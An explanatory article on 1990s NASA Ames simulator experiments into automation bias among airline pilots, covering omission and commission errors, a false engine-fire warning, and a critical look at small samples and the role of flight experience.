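# NASA Ames Simulator Experiments on Automation Bias in Airline Pilots

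## Airliner automation in the 1990s and the two errors under study

Automation bias means relying on an automated cue, such as a warning message or a computer's recommendation, instead of seeking and weighing the other available information. In the 1990s, psychologists at NASA's Ames Research Center in California and the University of Illinois at Chicago studied it in a series of experiments. They tested airline pilots in flight simulators and students on a desktop program, giving them an automated aid that was usually right but was set up to fail at times. Sometimes the aid did not announce an event that the instruments plainly showed, and sometimes it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Many participants missed the unannounced events, and many followed the false instructions. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either error. Holding people accountable for their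 performance helped in some experiments but not in others.

### What the computers did

The pilots in these experiments flew aircraft with glass cockpits, in which computer-driven screens replace most of the dials. The Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A320 are examples. Two pilots fly such an aircraft, whereas many earlier jets also carried a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems.

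The glass cockpit is built around the flight management system, the onboard computer that stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) described the version in the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. Its database held 32,500 navigation points, along with airports, runways and standard arrival and departure procedures. Another database, on the aircraft's drag and engines, let the computer calculate speeds and altitudes for the whole trip. Pilots typed instructions on a keypad below a small screen, the control display unit, which had 50 pages of text arranged as a branching menu.

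The autopilot moves the flight controls to follow the path, and an autothrottle sets engine power. For short-term changes, the pilots can skip the typing and dial a heading, speed or altitude into the mode control panel, a strip of knobs at the top of the instrument panel. A crew could leave the flying to these systems from shortly after takeoff through landing.

The Engine Indication and Crew Alerting System (EICAS) shows engine readings and alerts pilots to faults. It compares the readings with their limits and displays a message when one goes out of range. In some aircraft, it also displays the checklist to follow. This matters for the experiments because a pilot can normally check an EICAS message. If the message reports an engine fire, for example, the engine readings should look wrong too.

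### How a clearance gets into the aircraft

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft separated largely by giving them different altitudes, often only 1,000 feet apart. A clearance is an instruction to fly to a certain altitude or along a certain route. In *Altitude Deviations*, Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues (1993) traced what happens to a clearance, step by step.

Suppose a controller tells an aircraft at 18,000 feet to descend to 11,000. The "pilot flying" controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot, while the "pilot not flying" usually monitors and handles the radio. The pilot not flying reads the clearance back, and the controller listens for mistakes. One of the pilots then dials 11,000 into the altitude window. This sets both the autopilot's target and the reference for the altitude alerter, a separate device that warns when the aircraft approaches or departs from the target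 altitude. At 12,000 feet the pilot not flying calls out that there is one thousand to go. In a Boeing 757 or 767 the alerter's light comes on 100 feet later. The aircraft should then level off at 11,000 feet, within a tolerance of 300 feet. The controller can also watch the altitude on radar.

Pilots enter more complicated clearances into the flight management system, where small slips can have large effects. One crew had to cross a point ten miles west of a radio beacon at 10,000 feet. They left out a minus sign, and the computer placed the restriction ten miles east of the beacon, an error of 20 miles. The map display offers some protection because it draws the new route before the pilots activate it. But Billings pointed out that a route can look reasonable on the map without being the one the controller asked for.

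Most mistakes get caught because several people and devices check the same number. But the pilots have to keep checking, and Palmer and colleagues reproduced a first officer's account of a flight on which they stopped. The aircraft was descending with the autopilot set to level off at 15,000 feet. Both pilots were busy programming a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped path for aircraft waiting to land. The captain entered the wrong starting point, and the aircraft began an unexpected left turn, which both pilots noticed at once. The captain disconnected the autopilot to stop the turn. This also cancelled the automatic level-off, which neither pilot noticed. When a horn sounded at about 14,600 feet, the captain mistook it for the routine signal before level-off and announced that they were passing 16,000 feet for 15,000.

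The missed level-off was much harder to spot than the unwanted turn, because the aircraft failed to do something the crew did not yet expect it to do. Palmer and colleagues also saw the captain's mistaken call as an example of what the researcher Earl Wiener had named "primary/secondary task inversion," in which pilots gradually come to rely primarily on a device meant to back up their own reading of the altimeter.

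### Omission and commission errors

Two kinds of error follow from relying on automation in this way, and the experiments counted both.

An omission error is a failure to respond to an event because the automation did not announce it. Billings discussed a Northwest Airlines MD-82 that crashed on takeoff at Detroit. Procedures required the crew to check that the flaps and other systems were configured for takeoff, and they apparently did not. The automated system meant to warn them of a wrong configuration gave no warning.

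A commission error occurs when a pilot follows an automated directive that is wrong and that other available information contradicts. For example, a crew would make this error if they shut down a working engine because EICAS displayed a fire message, even though the engine's temperature and other readings were all normal. The definition covers both pilots who never looked at the other readings and pilots who looked but followed the message anyway. These are different failings, but researchers can't distinguish them using only a simulator's record of which button a pilot pressed.

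*Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper on glass-cockpit pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, applied the term to errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. This definition includes the cause of the error as well as the error itself. An experimenter can observe the error directly but has to infer that a shortcut caused it, since a pilot might also miss a gauge because of overwork or bad luck.

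Complacency is related to automation bias and often confused with it. It means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it has been reliable. Researchers can look for it even when nothing goes wrong, for instance by tracking how often a pilot looks at a display. Automation bias concerns what the pilot decides, and on what evidence. Either could lead to an omission error, but a commission error is harder to attribute to inattention alone, since the pilot has noticed the message and acted on it. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, considered the difference important for choosing a remedy, because better monitoring would address lapses of attention, while a flawed decision calls for changing how people use the information they have. Some researchers dispute whether light monitoring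 is a fault at all, arguing that people should check a system only as often as its reliability warrants.

### Where the research came from

Billings wrote in 1991 that airline accident rates had held steady or fallen over two decades, and that crashes of sound aircraft into terrain had dropped sharply since airliners began carrying ground-proximity warnings in 1975. He was worried about a smaller countertrend, a set of accidents and incidents that seemed to arise from the interaction between crews and their automation. After years of dependable service, crews had come to use warning systems as their first line of defence, although designers had meant them as a second.

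Official concern grew after a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, killing 264 people. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), by a team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), opens with that crash. The crew and the autopilot were working against each other, so the crash is not an example of automation bias as studied in the experiments, which concern people who go along with the automation too readily.

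NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA, and pilots and controllers send it voluntary reports of things that went wrong. In 1994 Mosier, Skitka and Korte published an analysis of such reports. Among the incidents in which they suspected overreliance on automation, 77% involved a probable failure of vigilance.

That figure covers only reports that analysts had already picked out as suspicious, and a pilot's admission that nobody was watching the instruments may have helped make a report look suspicious. It doesn't show how often pilots over-rely on automation. The reports are also voluntary. Some people file them out of concern for safety, and others because the FAA grants limited legal immunity to those who do. Palmer and colleagues, who used the same database, held that one can conclude little more with certainty than that some minimum number of incidents of each kind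 took place.

The researchers read 50 reports of altitude errors from glass cockpits and 50 from older ones. Ten of the glass-cockpit reports mentioned a failure to monitor the autopilot, against six of the others, and 13 mentioned skipped cross-checks, against eight. Because the researchers fixed the two groups at 50 each, these counts cannot be used to determine which kind of aircraft strays from its altitude more often. The counts also depend on what each pilot thought worth mentioning, so the differences may not reflect a real trend. Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many chances for error there were, a number the researcher sets in an experiment.

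Kathleen Mosier, who worked at Ames and later at San Francisco State University, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, led the research. Susan Heers and Mark Burdick were co-authors of the 1998 paper; Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives Burdick's affiliation as Ames. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the Chicago side of the work, described four years of close collaboration, motivated by the worry that automation, which industry and regulators had pushed into the cockpit to reduce human error, might be creating new kinds of error instead.

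The researchers considered three explanations for why people would rely on an aid in this way. The first is that it saves mental effort. A message that identifies the fault spares the pilot from working it out from several readings, and because the message is nearly always right, the shortcut nearly always works. The second is that people may treat the computer as an authority that knows better than they do. Mosier and her co-authors noted in 2017 that airlines and regulators sometimes require this deference, by having pilots act on ground-proximity and collision warnings over other sources. The third is that people share responsibility with the computer as they would with a colleague, and make less effort as a result. Psychologists call this social loafing when it happens among people. Skitka cited an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as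 many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If loafing is the cause, making each person accountable for the result ought to help. If pilots defer to the computer as an authority, getting them to look at the gauges may achieve little, because they will discount what they see there.

### Two kinds of simulator

In a full-mission simulation, a complete crew flies a whole trip in a complete cockpit, with radio calls, checklists and the usual interruptions. *Social psychology on the flight deck*, a paper on how personality and situation shape crews' behaviour, argues for this method because full crew and mission conditions give the most valuable information about what drives a crew's responses. But simulator time and professional crews are expensive, so the groups are small, and a crew can meet only a few staged faults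 before they start to expect the next one. Researchers also have less control, because crews make different choices along the way and may reach the same fault in quite different circumstances.

A part-task simulator reproduces only the displays and duties under study. The Chicago students used W/PANES, NASA Ames desktop software that combines tracking, map and gauge tasks. In one of Skitka's experiments, each student faced 100 events in about 67 minutes, or one every 40 seconds. This pace yields plenty of data, and the simulator can present exactly the same events to people with and without an automated aid. But events come far more often than on an airline flight, where hours may pass with nothing to report. The students also have no flying experience and no passengers to worry about. Ames ran part-task studies with airline pilots as well, who had the expertise but still weren't working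 under the full conditions of a flight.

Before all of these experiments, Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani watched crews decide whether to shut down an engine in a 1992 full-mission simulation at Ames.

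## The 1992 full-mission simulation of an engine shutdown

The engine-shutdown experiment began as a test of checklists. Airline crews read a checklist at set points in a flight and after a fault, and they sometimes skip an item or a whole list. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001), a Boeing analysis of two decades of airline accidents, described electronic checklists as a way to reduce or eliminate several errors of this kind. Palmer and Degani designed two electronic checklists at Ames and filmed crews using them in a simulator in the winter of 1990.

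Three publications drew on those flights. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) examined how the degree of automation affected the crews' performance and reported evidence of a possible drawback to a checklist that fully monitors the crew's work. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) examined the decision about the engine. Leon Segal then used the videotapes to study how pilots communicate without speaking. His *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (1994) described the design in detail and gave the number of crews that made each choice.

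### The crews and the simulator

Twenty-four pilots from one major US airline formed twelve crews. The researchers recruited them with posters in the airline's flight operations room and paid them $12.50 an hour. Each pilot took the role he or she held at the airline, captain or first officer. After a full day of training, each crew began a four-leg trip from San Francisco to Sacramento, then to Stockton, back to San Francisco and on to Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned four crews to each of three types of checklist.

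The simulator represented a twin-engine airliner with about 200 seats and a cockpit built around five colour touchscreens. Professional air traffic controllers handled the radio live, and one of them also played the pilots of other aircraft, using a device that disguised voices. The simulator operator acted as mechanic, dispatcher and flight attendant, and delivered documents to the cockpit in person. The crews also had to complete their airline's usual paperwork. The researchers did not use the simulator's motion system, so the crews could hear a damaged engine vibrating but could not feel it.

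### How the three checklists worked

Crews with the paper checklist had a printed card for normal procedures and a booklet for faults, modelled on Boeing's handbook. One pilot held the checklist and read the items aloud. The two electronic versions appeared on the lower half of a touchscreen in front of the pilot not flying. All crews used the controls on the upper half for the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems.

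With the manual-sensed checklist, the pilot touched each item to acknowledge it, and the computer then checked the aircraft. If the pilot touched "Flaps 25°", for example, the computer checked whether the flaps were at 25 degrees. If they were, the item turned green and the list moved on; otherwise, it turned amber. After the last item, the screen displayed any items the crew had skipped, which they then had to complete or deliberately override.

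The automatic-sensed checklist greatly reduced how often the crew had to touch items. As soon as it appeared, the computer scanned every item and turned the completed ones green. The crew dealt only with the white items, which were either incomplete or impossible for the computer to check, such as notifying the cabin. The computer could sense about 70% of the items.

Both versions could therefore catch a forgotten step. But they sensed only whether the crew had carried out an item, so they would not detect an engine shutdown performed correctly on the wrong engine.

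### The engine problem

Before the leg to Los Angeles, the crew learned of birds near the end of the runway. Soon after takeoff, an engine fire light came on for nine seconds, along with an audible warning. At about the same time, the pilots of an aircraft that had taken off from a parallel runway radioed that they had hit birds and wanted to return. There were no other signs of fire, such as a very high engine temperature, but both engines had lost performance, and the right one was producing very little thrust.

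Mosier described the same problem from the captain's point of view in a later book chapter on automated decision aids. An "ENGINE FIRE" message appeared for the left engine, and the electronic checklist for that fire came up automatically, with a shutdown among its steps. The left engine's readings worsened for a few moments and then recovered. The right engine's readings were deteriorating rapidly, but neither the warning display nor the checklist drew attention to them. A crew that followed the checklist would shut down the healthier engine and have to fly back on the failing one.

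The researchers counted shutting down the left engine as the error and keeping both engines running as correct. All twelve crews landed safely, including those that made this dangerous error.

The problem was more ambiguous than the definition of a commission error suggests, because birds had probably damaged the left engine too, and its readings briefly supported the warning. When Skitka later adapted the problem for a student questionnaire, she made the conflict between the warning and the gauges clearer by having the gauges show the left engine as normal. Airline pilots flying alone at Ames later received a fire message that was entirely false.

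The two accounts also differ on how the checklist appeared. Mosier wrote that it came up automatically, whereas Segal criticised the design for automating the items but leaving the pilots to choose the checklist. The difference affects what the experiment tested. A checklist that appeared on its own would have prompted the electronic crews to shut down the engine before they had diagnosed the fault, while the paper crews had to look up the procedure. If the pilots called it up themselves, they had already decided to treat the problem as a fire.

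### One crew out of four, and three out of four

Aviation Today reported the result as 25% with paper checklists and 75% with "auto-sensing equipment". It described the first group as pilots and the second as crews, and credited the study to "other researchers", although Mosier was an author of both this study and the student experiment that was the article's main subject. The percentages are correct for two of the three groups, but they omit the third, which used the manual-sensed checklist, and do not show how few crews took part. The table shows the counts and the scores, out of five, from an experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit and rated every crew.

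| Checklist | Crews that shut down the left engine | Communication and decisions | Workload management | Checklists, procedures and handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 of 4 | 3.88 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Manual-sensed | 2 of 4 | 3.83 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Automatic-sensed | 3 of 4 | 4.3 | 3.75 | 4.2 |

One of the three automatic-sensed crews restarted the engine immediately. Across both electronic versions, five of eight crews (63%) shut the engine down, so the 75% figure does not apply to electronic checklists in general.

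The gap between 25% and 75% is a difference of two crews. Segal noted that the analysis of the shutdowns included no rigorous statistics. Four of the eight crews in the paper and automatic-sensed groups shut down the engine. Suppose those same four crews would have done so with either checklist. Of the 70 ways to divide eight crews into two groups of four, 34 put at least three of the four shutdowns in the same group. Chance would therefore produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, nearly half the time.

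The rise from one crew to two to three follows the degree of automation, but it could be due to chance. If the checklists had no effect, random assignment of all twelve crews would still give the automatic-sensed group at least two more shutdowns than the paper group about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the true rates are also wide, at about 1% to 81% for one crew out of four and about 19% to 99% for three out of four.

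The experiment gives better evidence that crews make this error at all. Six of the twelve crews shut down the engine that was recovering, though they were working pilots in a realistic cockpit with the readings for both engines in front of them. One of the six had only a paper checklist, so crews can make the mistake without an electronic checklist.

### Whether a shutdown meant poor performance

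The observer's scores conflict with the shutdown counts. He gave the automatic-sensed crews the highest marks in all three categories, although three of those four crews shut down the engine. He also rated pilots individually during the emergency, and the manual-sensed group scored lowest, while the other two groups did not differ reliably. Two former airline captains also rated the videotapes, but they gave nearly everyone a three and did not agree with each other, so Segal discarded their scores.

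The observer's judgments are also limited evidence, because he was one person and could see which checklist each crew had. His categories mostly concerned how the pilots worked together, and a crew that divides the work well and communicates politely can still shut down the wrong engine.

Segal also questioned whether the shutdown was the right thing to measure. The birds struck just after takeoff, and many airlines train pilots to land first and sort out the problem on the ground. By that standard the best crews were those that got back fastest, and five of the six fastest had an electronic checklist. This is weak evidence for the electronic versions, because eight of the twelve crews had one, and chance alone would put about four in the top six. The ranking also used the time for the whole leg, including the checklists before takeoff, which the automatic-sensed crews completed faster. Speed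 is a reasonable second measure of performance, but a crew can return quickly with both engines running, so a fast return doesn't make shutting down the better engine a good decision.

### What the crews talked about

The researchers also counted the pieces of information that each crew discussed. Crews with more automated checklists discussed fewer, and crews that kept both engines running discussed more information about the state of the aircraft than those that shut one down. This suggests that a checklist might lead to the error by putting the procedure in front of the crew, who may then stop looking for evidence about what is wrong. Mosier and colleagues similarly warned that crews may come to rely on the checklist's indication of the aircraft's state instead of checking the systems themselves.

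Segal found no difference between the three groups in how often the pilots spoke to each other, so the crews with more automation were not simply quieter. Crews that shut down the engine did 58% of their talking between the bird strike and landing, compared with 45% for the other crews. Segal could not tell whether the extra talk led to the shutdown or resulted from it. It may well have been a result, since shutting down an engine gives a crew more steps to coordinate.

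Counting what pilots say aloud is also an imperfect measure of what they know, because a pilot can read an engine gauge without mentioning it. Segal's team could not resolve this from the videotapes, because they coded only looks towards the other pilot's checklist display, and the cameras, mounted behind the pilots, could miss a quick glance. Without eye-tracking equipment, they could not tell whether a crew had overlooked the failing right engine or had seen its readings and trusted the fire warning anyway.

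### What the comparison could not separate

The clearest comparison is between the two electronic checklists, which looked alike and differed mainly in whether the pilot had to acknowledge every item. It is a comparison of two crews with three, one of which quickly changed its mind.

The paper and electronic groups differed in several ways that could have affected the decision. The electronic crews used a touchscreen, had a computer checking their work and, according to Mosier, were shown the fire procedure without asking for it. The manual-sensed checklist kept the non-flying pilot busy, which may have left less time for the engine readings. A difference in the advice itself is a less likely explanation, because each procedure had the same number of action items in all three versions.

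All the crews, including those given the procedure on paper, received the same fire warning. The experiment therefore compared ways of presenting a procedure after an automated alarm. No group faced the failing engine without the alarm, so the experiment cannot show how many shutdowns the alarm itself caused.

Pilots memorize the first steps of some emergency procedures so that they can act before anyone has found the checklist. Mosier and colleagues compared performing these steps from memory with performing them from the checklist, and concluded that working from memory also discourages crews from gathering information. If so, part of the danger comes from having a ready-made response, whether from a computer or from memory, and deference to the computer only partly explains the shutdowns.

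But checklist type is the only condition that Segal says the researchers assigned, so the crews probably sorted themselves into the memory and checklist groups by what they did in the emergency. A crew already convinced that the engine was on fire would be more likely both to act from memory and to shut it down, even if relying on memory had no effect on the decision. The researchers also couldn't easily separate the effect of memory from that of checklist type, because dividing twelve crews by both would leave an average of two in each group.

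## Solo airline pilots: missed events, a false fire warning and flight experience

In the 1992 simulation, the crews had some reason to believe the fire warning, because birds had probably damaged the left engine. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick removed that ambiguity in their experiment with solo pilots, published in 1998. EICAS displayed an engine fire warning that no other cockpit indicator supported, and every pilot shut down the working engine. The researchers also staged three failures in which the automation mishandled an instruction and gave no alert. On average, the pilots missed about 55% of these failures.

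### The pilots and the flights

Twenty-five airline pilots who flew glass-cockpit aircraft took part. They flew between Los Angeles and San Francisco in a part-task simulator whose displays, according to Aviation Today, closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400.

Each pilot flew alone, which no airline pilot does on a real flight, so nobody else could check an altitude setting or question a decision to shut down an engine. The error rates therefore don't estimate what happens on airline flights, although a second pilot turned out to help less than one might expect. Testing pilots alone makes it possible to attribute each result to one person. When a crew of two misses a wrong altitude, it is hard to say whose monitoring failed.

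In a briefing before the flight, the pilots were reminded that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the EICAS message. In a real 747-400, for example, a fire also rings a bell and lights up the switch that the crew uses to fight it. Part-task simulators leave out some cockpit features, so without the reminder, a pilot who heard no bell might have assumed that the simulator didn't have one.

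The researchers also told some pilots they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference to the errors, so the rates below cover all pilots together.

### Three failures without an alert

In the first failure, the automation loaded an altitude clearance incorrectly. The aircraft would climb or descend smoothly and level off at the wrong altitude, so nothing would look odd to the pilot. To catch the error, the pilot had to remember the clearance and compare it with the target altitude on the displays. An altitude alerter that shares its setting with the autopilot would be little help, because it would check the aircraft against the same wrong altitude.

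In the second failure, the automation did not carry out a commanded change of heading. The heading displays did not show the expected turn, but the pilot could notice this only by looking again after checking the command.

In the third failure, the automation loaded the wrong radio frequency. The radio display showed it, and the pilot again had to compare it with the instruction. On a real flight, a crew that missed the error would call the next controller and get no answer, or reach the wrong one. They would probably discover the mistake within minutes but be out of contact until then.

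The table gives the share of pilots who missed each failure. The confidence intervals, calculated from the number of pilots, show the range of true rates compatible with the results.

| Failure | What the pilot had to compare | Pilots who missed it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude loaded incorrectly | Clearance and target altitude | 44% (11 of 25) | 24% to 65% |
| Heading change not carried out | Commanded and actual heading | 48% (12 of 25) | 28% to 69% |
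| Radio frequency loaded incorrectly | Instruction and radio display | 71% (17 of 24) | 49% to 87% |

The counts were calculated from the percentages. No whole number of pilots out of 25 gives 71%, but 17 out of 24 does, so one pilot probably had no usable result for the radio event. The average of the three rates is 54%, close to the overall figure of about 55%.

With so few pilots, the intervals are wide, and the true miss rate for the altitude failure could be as low as one pilot in four or as high as two in three. Even one in four would be worrying, because this error can put two aircraft at the same height. The 55% average depends on which failures the researchers chose, so it should not be applied to airline pilots in general. It would have been higher with three radio failures and lower with three altitude failures.

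These events also differ from the typical omission error, in which something goes wrong with the aircraft and a warning system gives no alert. Here the automation itself made a mistake on a task the pilot had handed over or seen it take on, and the pilot had to check the result. That is more like proofreading than watching a gauge for trouble, and a person could be good at one and poor at the other.

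As with the 1992 shutdowns, the errors alone do not show what the pilots had looked at. Some may never have checked the target altitude, while others may have misread it or misremembered the clearance.

### The false fire warning

Pilots did not need such vigilance to notice the fire message, which was designed to get their attention. It tested how they would respond. Mosier and colleagues reported in their 2017 review of research on cockpit automation that all of the pilots shut down the working engine, while Aviation Today reported that "virtually all" of them did.

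If all 25 pilots shut down the engine, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 86% to 100%, so the result doesn't show that every such pilot would do the same. If only 20 pilots got as far as the warning and all of them shut down the engine, the lower limit would be 83%. If "virtually all" meant that one pilot out of 25 left the engine running, the interval would be 80% to just under 100%. On any of these readings, the great majority of such pilots would have shut down the engine in this simulator.

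The interval accounts for the small number of pilots, but not for the fact that each pilot received only one false warning, which was for a fire. Pilots drill their response to an engine fire more than almost any other emergency procedure, and waiting can be disastrous if the fire is real. They might have been far more suspicious of a false message about a cabin temperature sensor. The 100% figure therefore applies to a false fire message and is not a general rate of commission errors. For the same reason, the gap between 55% and 100% does not show that pilots are more prone to commission errors than to omission errors. Pilots in this experiment could avoid an omission error by noticing a discrepancy, but they had to resist an alarm to avoid the commission error.

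The shutdown rate was higher than in 1992, when six of twelve crews shut down the engine named in the fire warning, even though the 1992 warning had more evidence behind it. If the two groups had been equally likely to shut down the engine, all six exceptions would have been 1992 crews only about once in 2,500 times. The 1992 crews may have been more reluctant because they had someone to talk to, or because their other engine was failing and a shutdown left them with very little thrust. The solo pilots had no second engine problem. The experiments differed in too many other ways, including the simulator and the type of checklist, to say which of these mattered.

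### What the pilots said afterwards

The pilots had shut down the engine with no sign of fire other than an EICAS message. According to Aviation Today, however, they wrote in a questionnaire after the flights that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer not to shut down the engine.

The questionnaire answers make it unlikely that the shutdowns happened because the pilots thought one message was sufficient. By the time they answered, they knew it wasn't. They may have inferred this from the question itself, but they had already learned about the other five indicators in the briefing, so the idea was probably not new to them.

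That leaves two possibilities. Some pilots may have known the rule but failed to apply it because the alarm set off a practised response before they had checked anything. Others may have believed they were applying it. Many pilots later remembered seeing signs of fire that had never appeared, and for a pilot with such a memory, the shutdown was consistent with the answer. These possibilities call for different training. A pilot who skips the check needs to slow down, but another reminder to check will not help a pilot who wrongly believes that the check confirmed the fire.

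A similar gap between stated and actual practice may exist outside the simulator. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, described a study of pilots' incident reports that she conducted with Jacobson. Pilots tended to describe reacting quickly to what they saw when they reported traffic problems in good visibility, but more often described checking one indicator against another before diagnosing equipment problems. An engine fire message is an equipment problem, so by this account the pilots in the simulator should have cross-checked it. But incident reports, like the questionnaire answers, are written after the event by pilots who would want to have made a careful diagnosis, whereas the simulator recorded what pilots did.

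Urgency is a plausible part of the explanation, because a fire message puts pilots under time pressure. In a later experiment that Mosier summarized in the same article, pilots had to diagnose faults from indicators that sometimes conflicted. When the indicators conflicted, pilots generally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, however, they searched significantly less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Conflicting indicators made the harm from time pressure worse.

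The simulator setting may also have contributed. Pilots use simulators to practise emergencies, and in training an engine fire warning nearly always means that the instructor has simulated a fire. Pilots trained this way have good reason to believe the message in a simulator, and would perhaps be slower to shut down an engine on a real flight with passengers. The experiment cannot measure how much this mattered. The setting is less of a concern for the three quiet failures, since pilots who expect staged problems ought to be more watchful than usual.

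### Whether experience helped

In the 1998 experiment, pilots with more flight hours and more years of flying were no better at catching the automation's failures. With 25 pilots, though, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of experience.

A correlation could not have shown whether experience affected responses to the false fire warning, because every pilot shut down the engine, leaving no variation to compare with experience. Long experience did not guarantee that a pilot would avoid this error, since some very experienced pilots made it. But experience could still affect how readily pilots shut down an engine in situations where some do and others don't.

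The three quiet failures did produce a little variation in pilots' scores. A pilot could miss from none to all three, so the score has only four possible values, and luck would move many pilots up or down by one. Such a coarse, noisy score makes any real correlation look weaker than it is.

The size of the group sets a further limit. Suppose that a true correlation, *r*, exists between flight hours and errors among airline pilots. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting such a relationship at the conventional 5% significance level. The calculation uses a transformed version of the correlation:

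*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

With *n* pilots, the standard error of *z* is approximately 1/√(*n* − 3), which for 25 pilots is 1/√22, or 0.213. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true value of *z* must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, or 0.597, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53.

A correlation of 0.53 is large for research of this kind. It would mean that differences in experience accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in errors. The experiment probably would not have detected a smaller correlation. If the true correlation were 0.3, positive or negative, a sample of 25 pilots would have only about a 30% chance of giving a significant result. Raising that chance to the usual 80% would take about 85 pilots.

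The same arithmetic shows why it is hard to tell whether experience made no difference or increased errors. If the correlation in the sample were zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true value would run from about −0.40 to 0.40. If it were 0.2, with more experienced pilots making slightly more errors, the interval would run from −0.21 to 0.55. Either result would be compatible with experience moderately reducing errors, moderately increasing them or having no effect. The data do make it unlikely that experience offers strong protection.

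The pilots were also too much alike for a good test of the effect of experience. All of them already flew airliners, so the comparison was between experienced and very experienced pilots, and it is weak evidence about how airline pilots differ from beginners. Flight hours and years of flying also tend to rise together, along with age, so the two are nearly the same measure and don't provide independent tests.

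Total flight hours may be the wrong measure. A pilot who had spent 20 years in older aircraft before moving to a glass cockpit would have many hours but little practice with its automation. Practice with automation could also have opposing effects, because pilots learn where the computer tends to go wrong but also see it be right thousands of times. In their review, Mosier and colleagues concluded that experience with reliable systems increases trust in them and may encourage people to monitor less. If greater skill and greater trust offset each other, the overall correlation could be close to zero even though experience mattered a good deal.

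### The argument that experience can do harm

Mosier went further in 2009 and argued that experience can work against a pilot in an electronic cockpit. She based her argument on psychologist Kenneth Hammond's distinction between two standards for a good judgment. A judgment has correspondence if it matches the outside world, such as the actual distance to the runway, and coherence if it is consistent with all the other available information.

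Early pilots depended on correspondence, judging heights, distances and clouds by eye. With practice, they learned to do this quickly and without conscious calculation. In Mosier's example, a novice deciding when to start a descent combines calculations with landmarks outside, while an experienced pilot may look out of the window and recognize the right moment.

In a glass cockpit, the instruments are nearly always accurate, and the pilot's task is to check that they agree with each other and with what the aircraft should be doing. This takes deliberate comparison of numbers and settings, because a wrong setting can look almost the same as a right one at a glance. Mosier's example was the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, France, in January 1992. Investigators believed that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the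 entry "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at that rate and hit a mountain several miles short of the airport.

All four events in the 1998 experiment fit this description because each involved a mismatch between things that should have agreed: the target and the clearance, the heading and the command, the frequency and the instruction, or the fire message and the engine's condition. Pilots could not have detected any of these failures of coherence by looking out of the window, so skill at judging the outside world, which is much of what long experience gives a pilot, would not have helped. This is a good explanation of why experience might make no difference.

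Mosier's stronger claim was that experience can create "false coherence", a tendency to see what one expects instead of what is there. An experienced pilot knows the signs of an engine fire and may fill in missing ones. Her evidence was the false memories of fire indicators among pilots in this experiment and in the later one with crews. But all the pilots in both experiments were experienced. To show that experience was responsible, researchers would have to find that the false memories were more common among pilots with more experience, or more common among pilots than among novices who had learned the same signs from a manual. The idea is reasonable and consistent with the false memories, but they could also have arisen because people ordinarily tend to remember good reasons for what they have done.

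### What did predict the errors

The importance of the event was one of two better predictors of which events a pilot would miss. In the 1998 experiment, the pilots rated the altitude and heading failures as the most critical to safety, and they missed these two least often, at 44% and 48%, compared with 71% for the radio frequency failure. Event importance was also among the strongest predictors in the experiment with two-pilot crews that Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell published in 2001.

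This suggests that pilots ration their checking and check more where a mistake would be more serious. That is sensible for someone with too much to watch, and it does not fit well with the idea that people stop monitoring once a computer is in charge. Their checking was still far from adequate, since nearly half of the pilots missed failures that they themselves considered critical.

The events differed in more than importance. An aircraft's altitude and heading appear on the displays that pilots scan most often, and stay there as long as the error lasts. A wrong altitude or heading also changes where the aircraft goes, which gives the pilot more chances to notice. A radio frequency is a number on a panel that the pilot may have no reason to look at again until the next call. Perhaps the pilots caught the altitude error more often because they cared more about it, or perhaps it was easier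 to see. An experiment could separate these explanations by making an unimportant error prominent and an important one obscure. The difference in 1998 was also only about six pilots, which would be suggestive at best if the crew results didn't support it.

In the 2001 experiment, crews flew a control leg as a baseline before the experimental legs. Performance on the control leg and the importance of the event were the best predictors of performance on the experimental legs. Both were better predictors than flight experience.

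The control-leg result helps answer whether missing a failure is mostly bad luck, which the solo experiment left open. If every crew had the same chance of missing each event, a crew's record on one leg would not predict its record on the next. Some crews must have been consistently better than others, at least for the length of the session. They may have had better monitoring habits, been less tired that day or adapted to the simulator more quickly, and one session is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Retesting the same crews some months later would show whether the difference was lasting.

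An airline might learn more about a pilot's monitoring from one flight with a few hidden failures than from a logbook. In the solo experiment, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

### No pilots flew without the automation

The most serious limitation of the 1998 experiment is that it had no comparison group, since every pilot flew with the automation. It therefore measured how often the pilots made errors, but not how many of those errors the automation caused.

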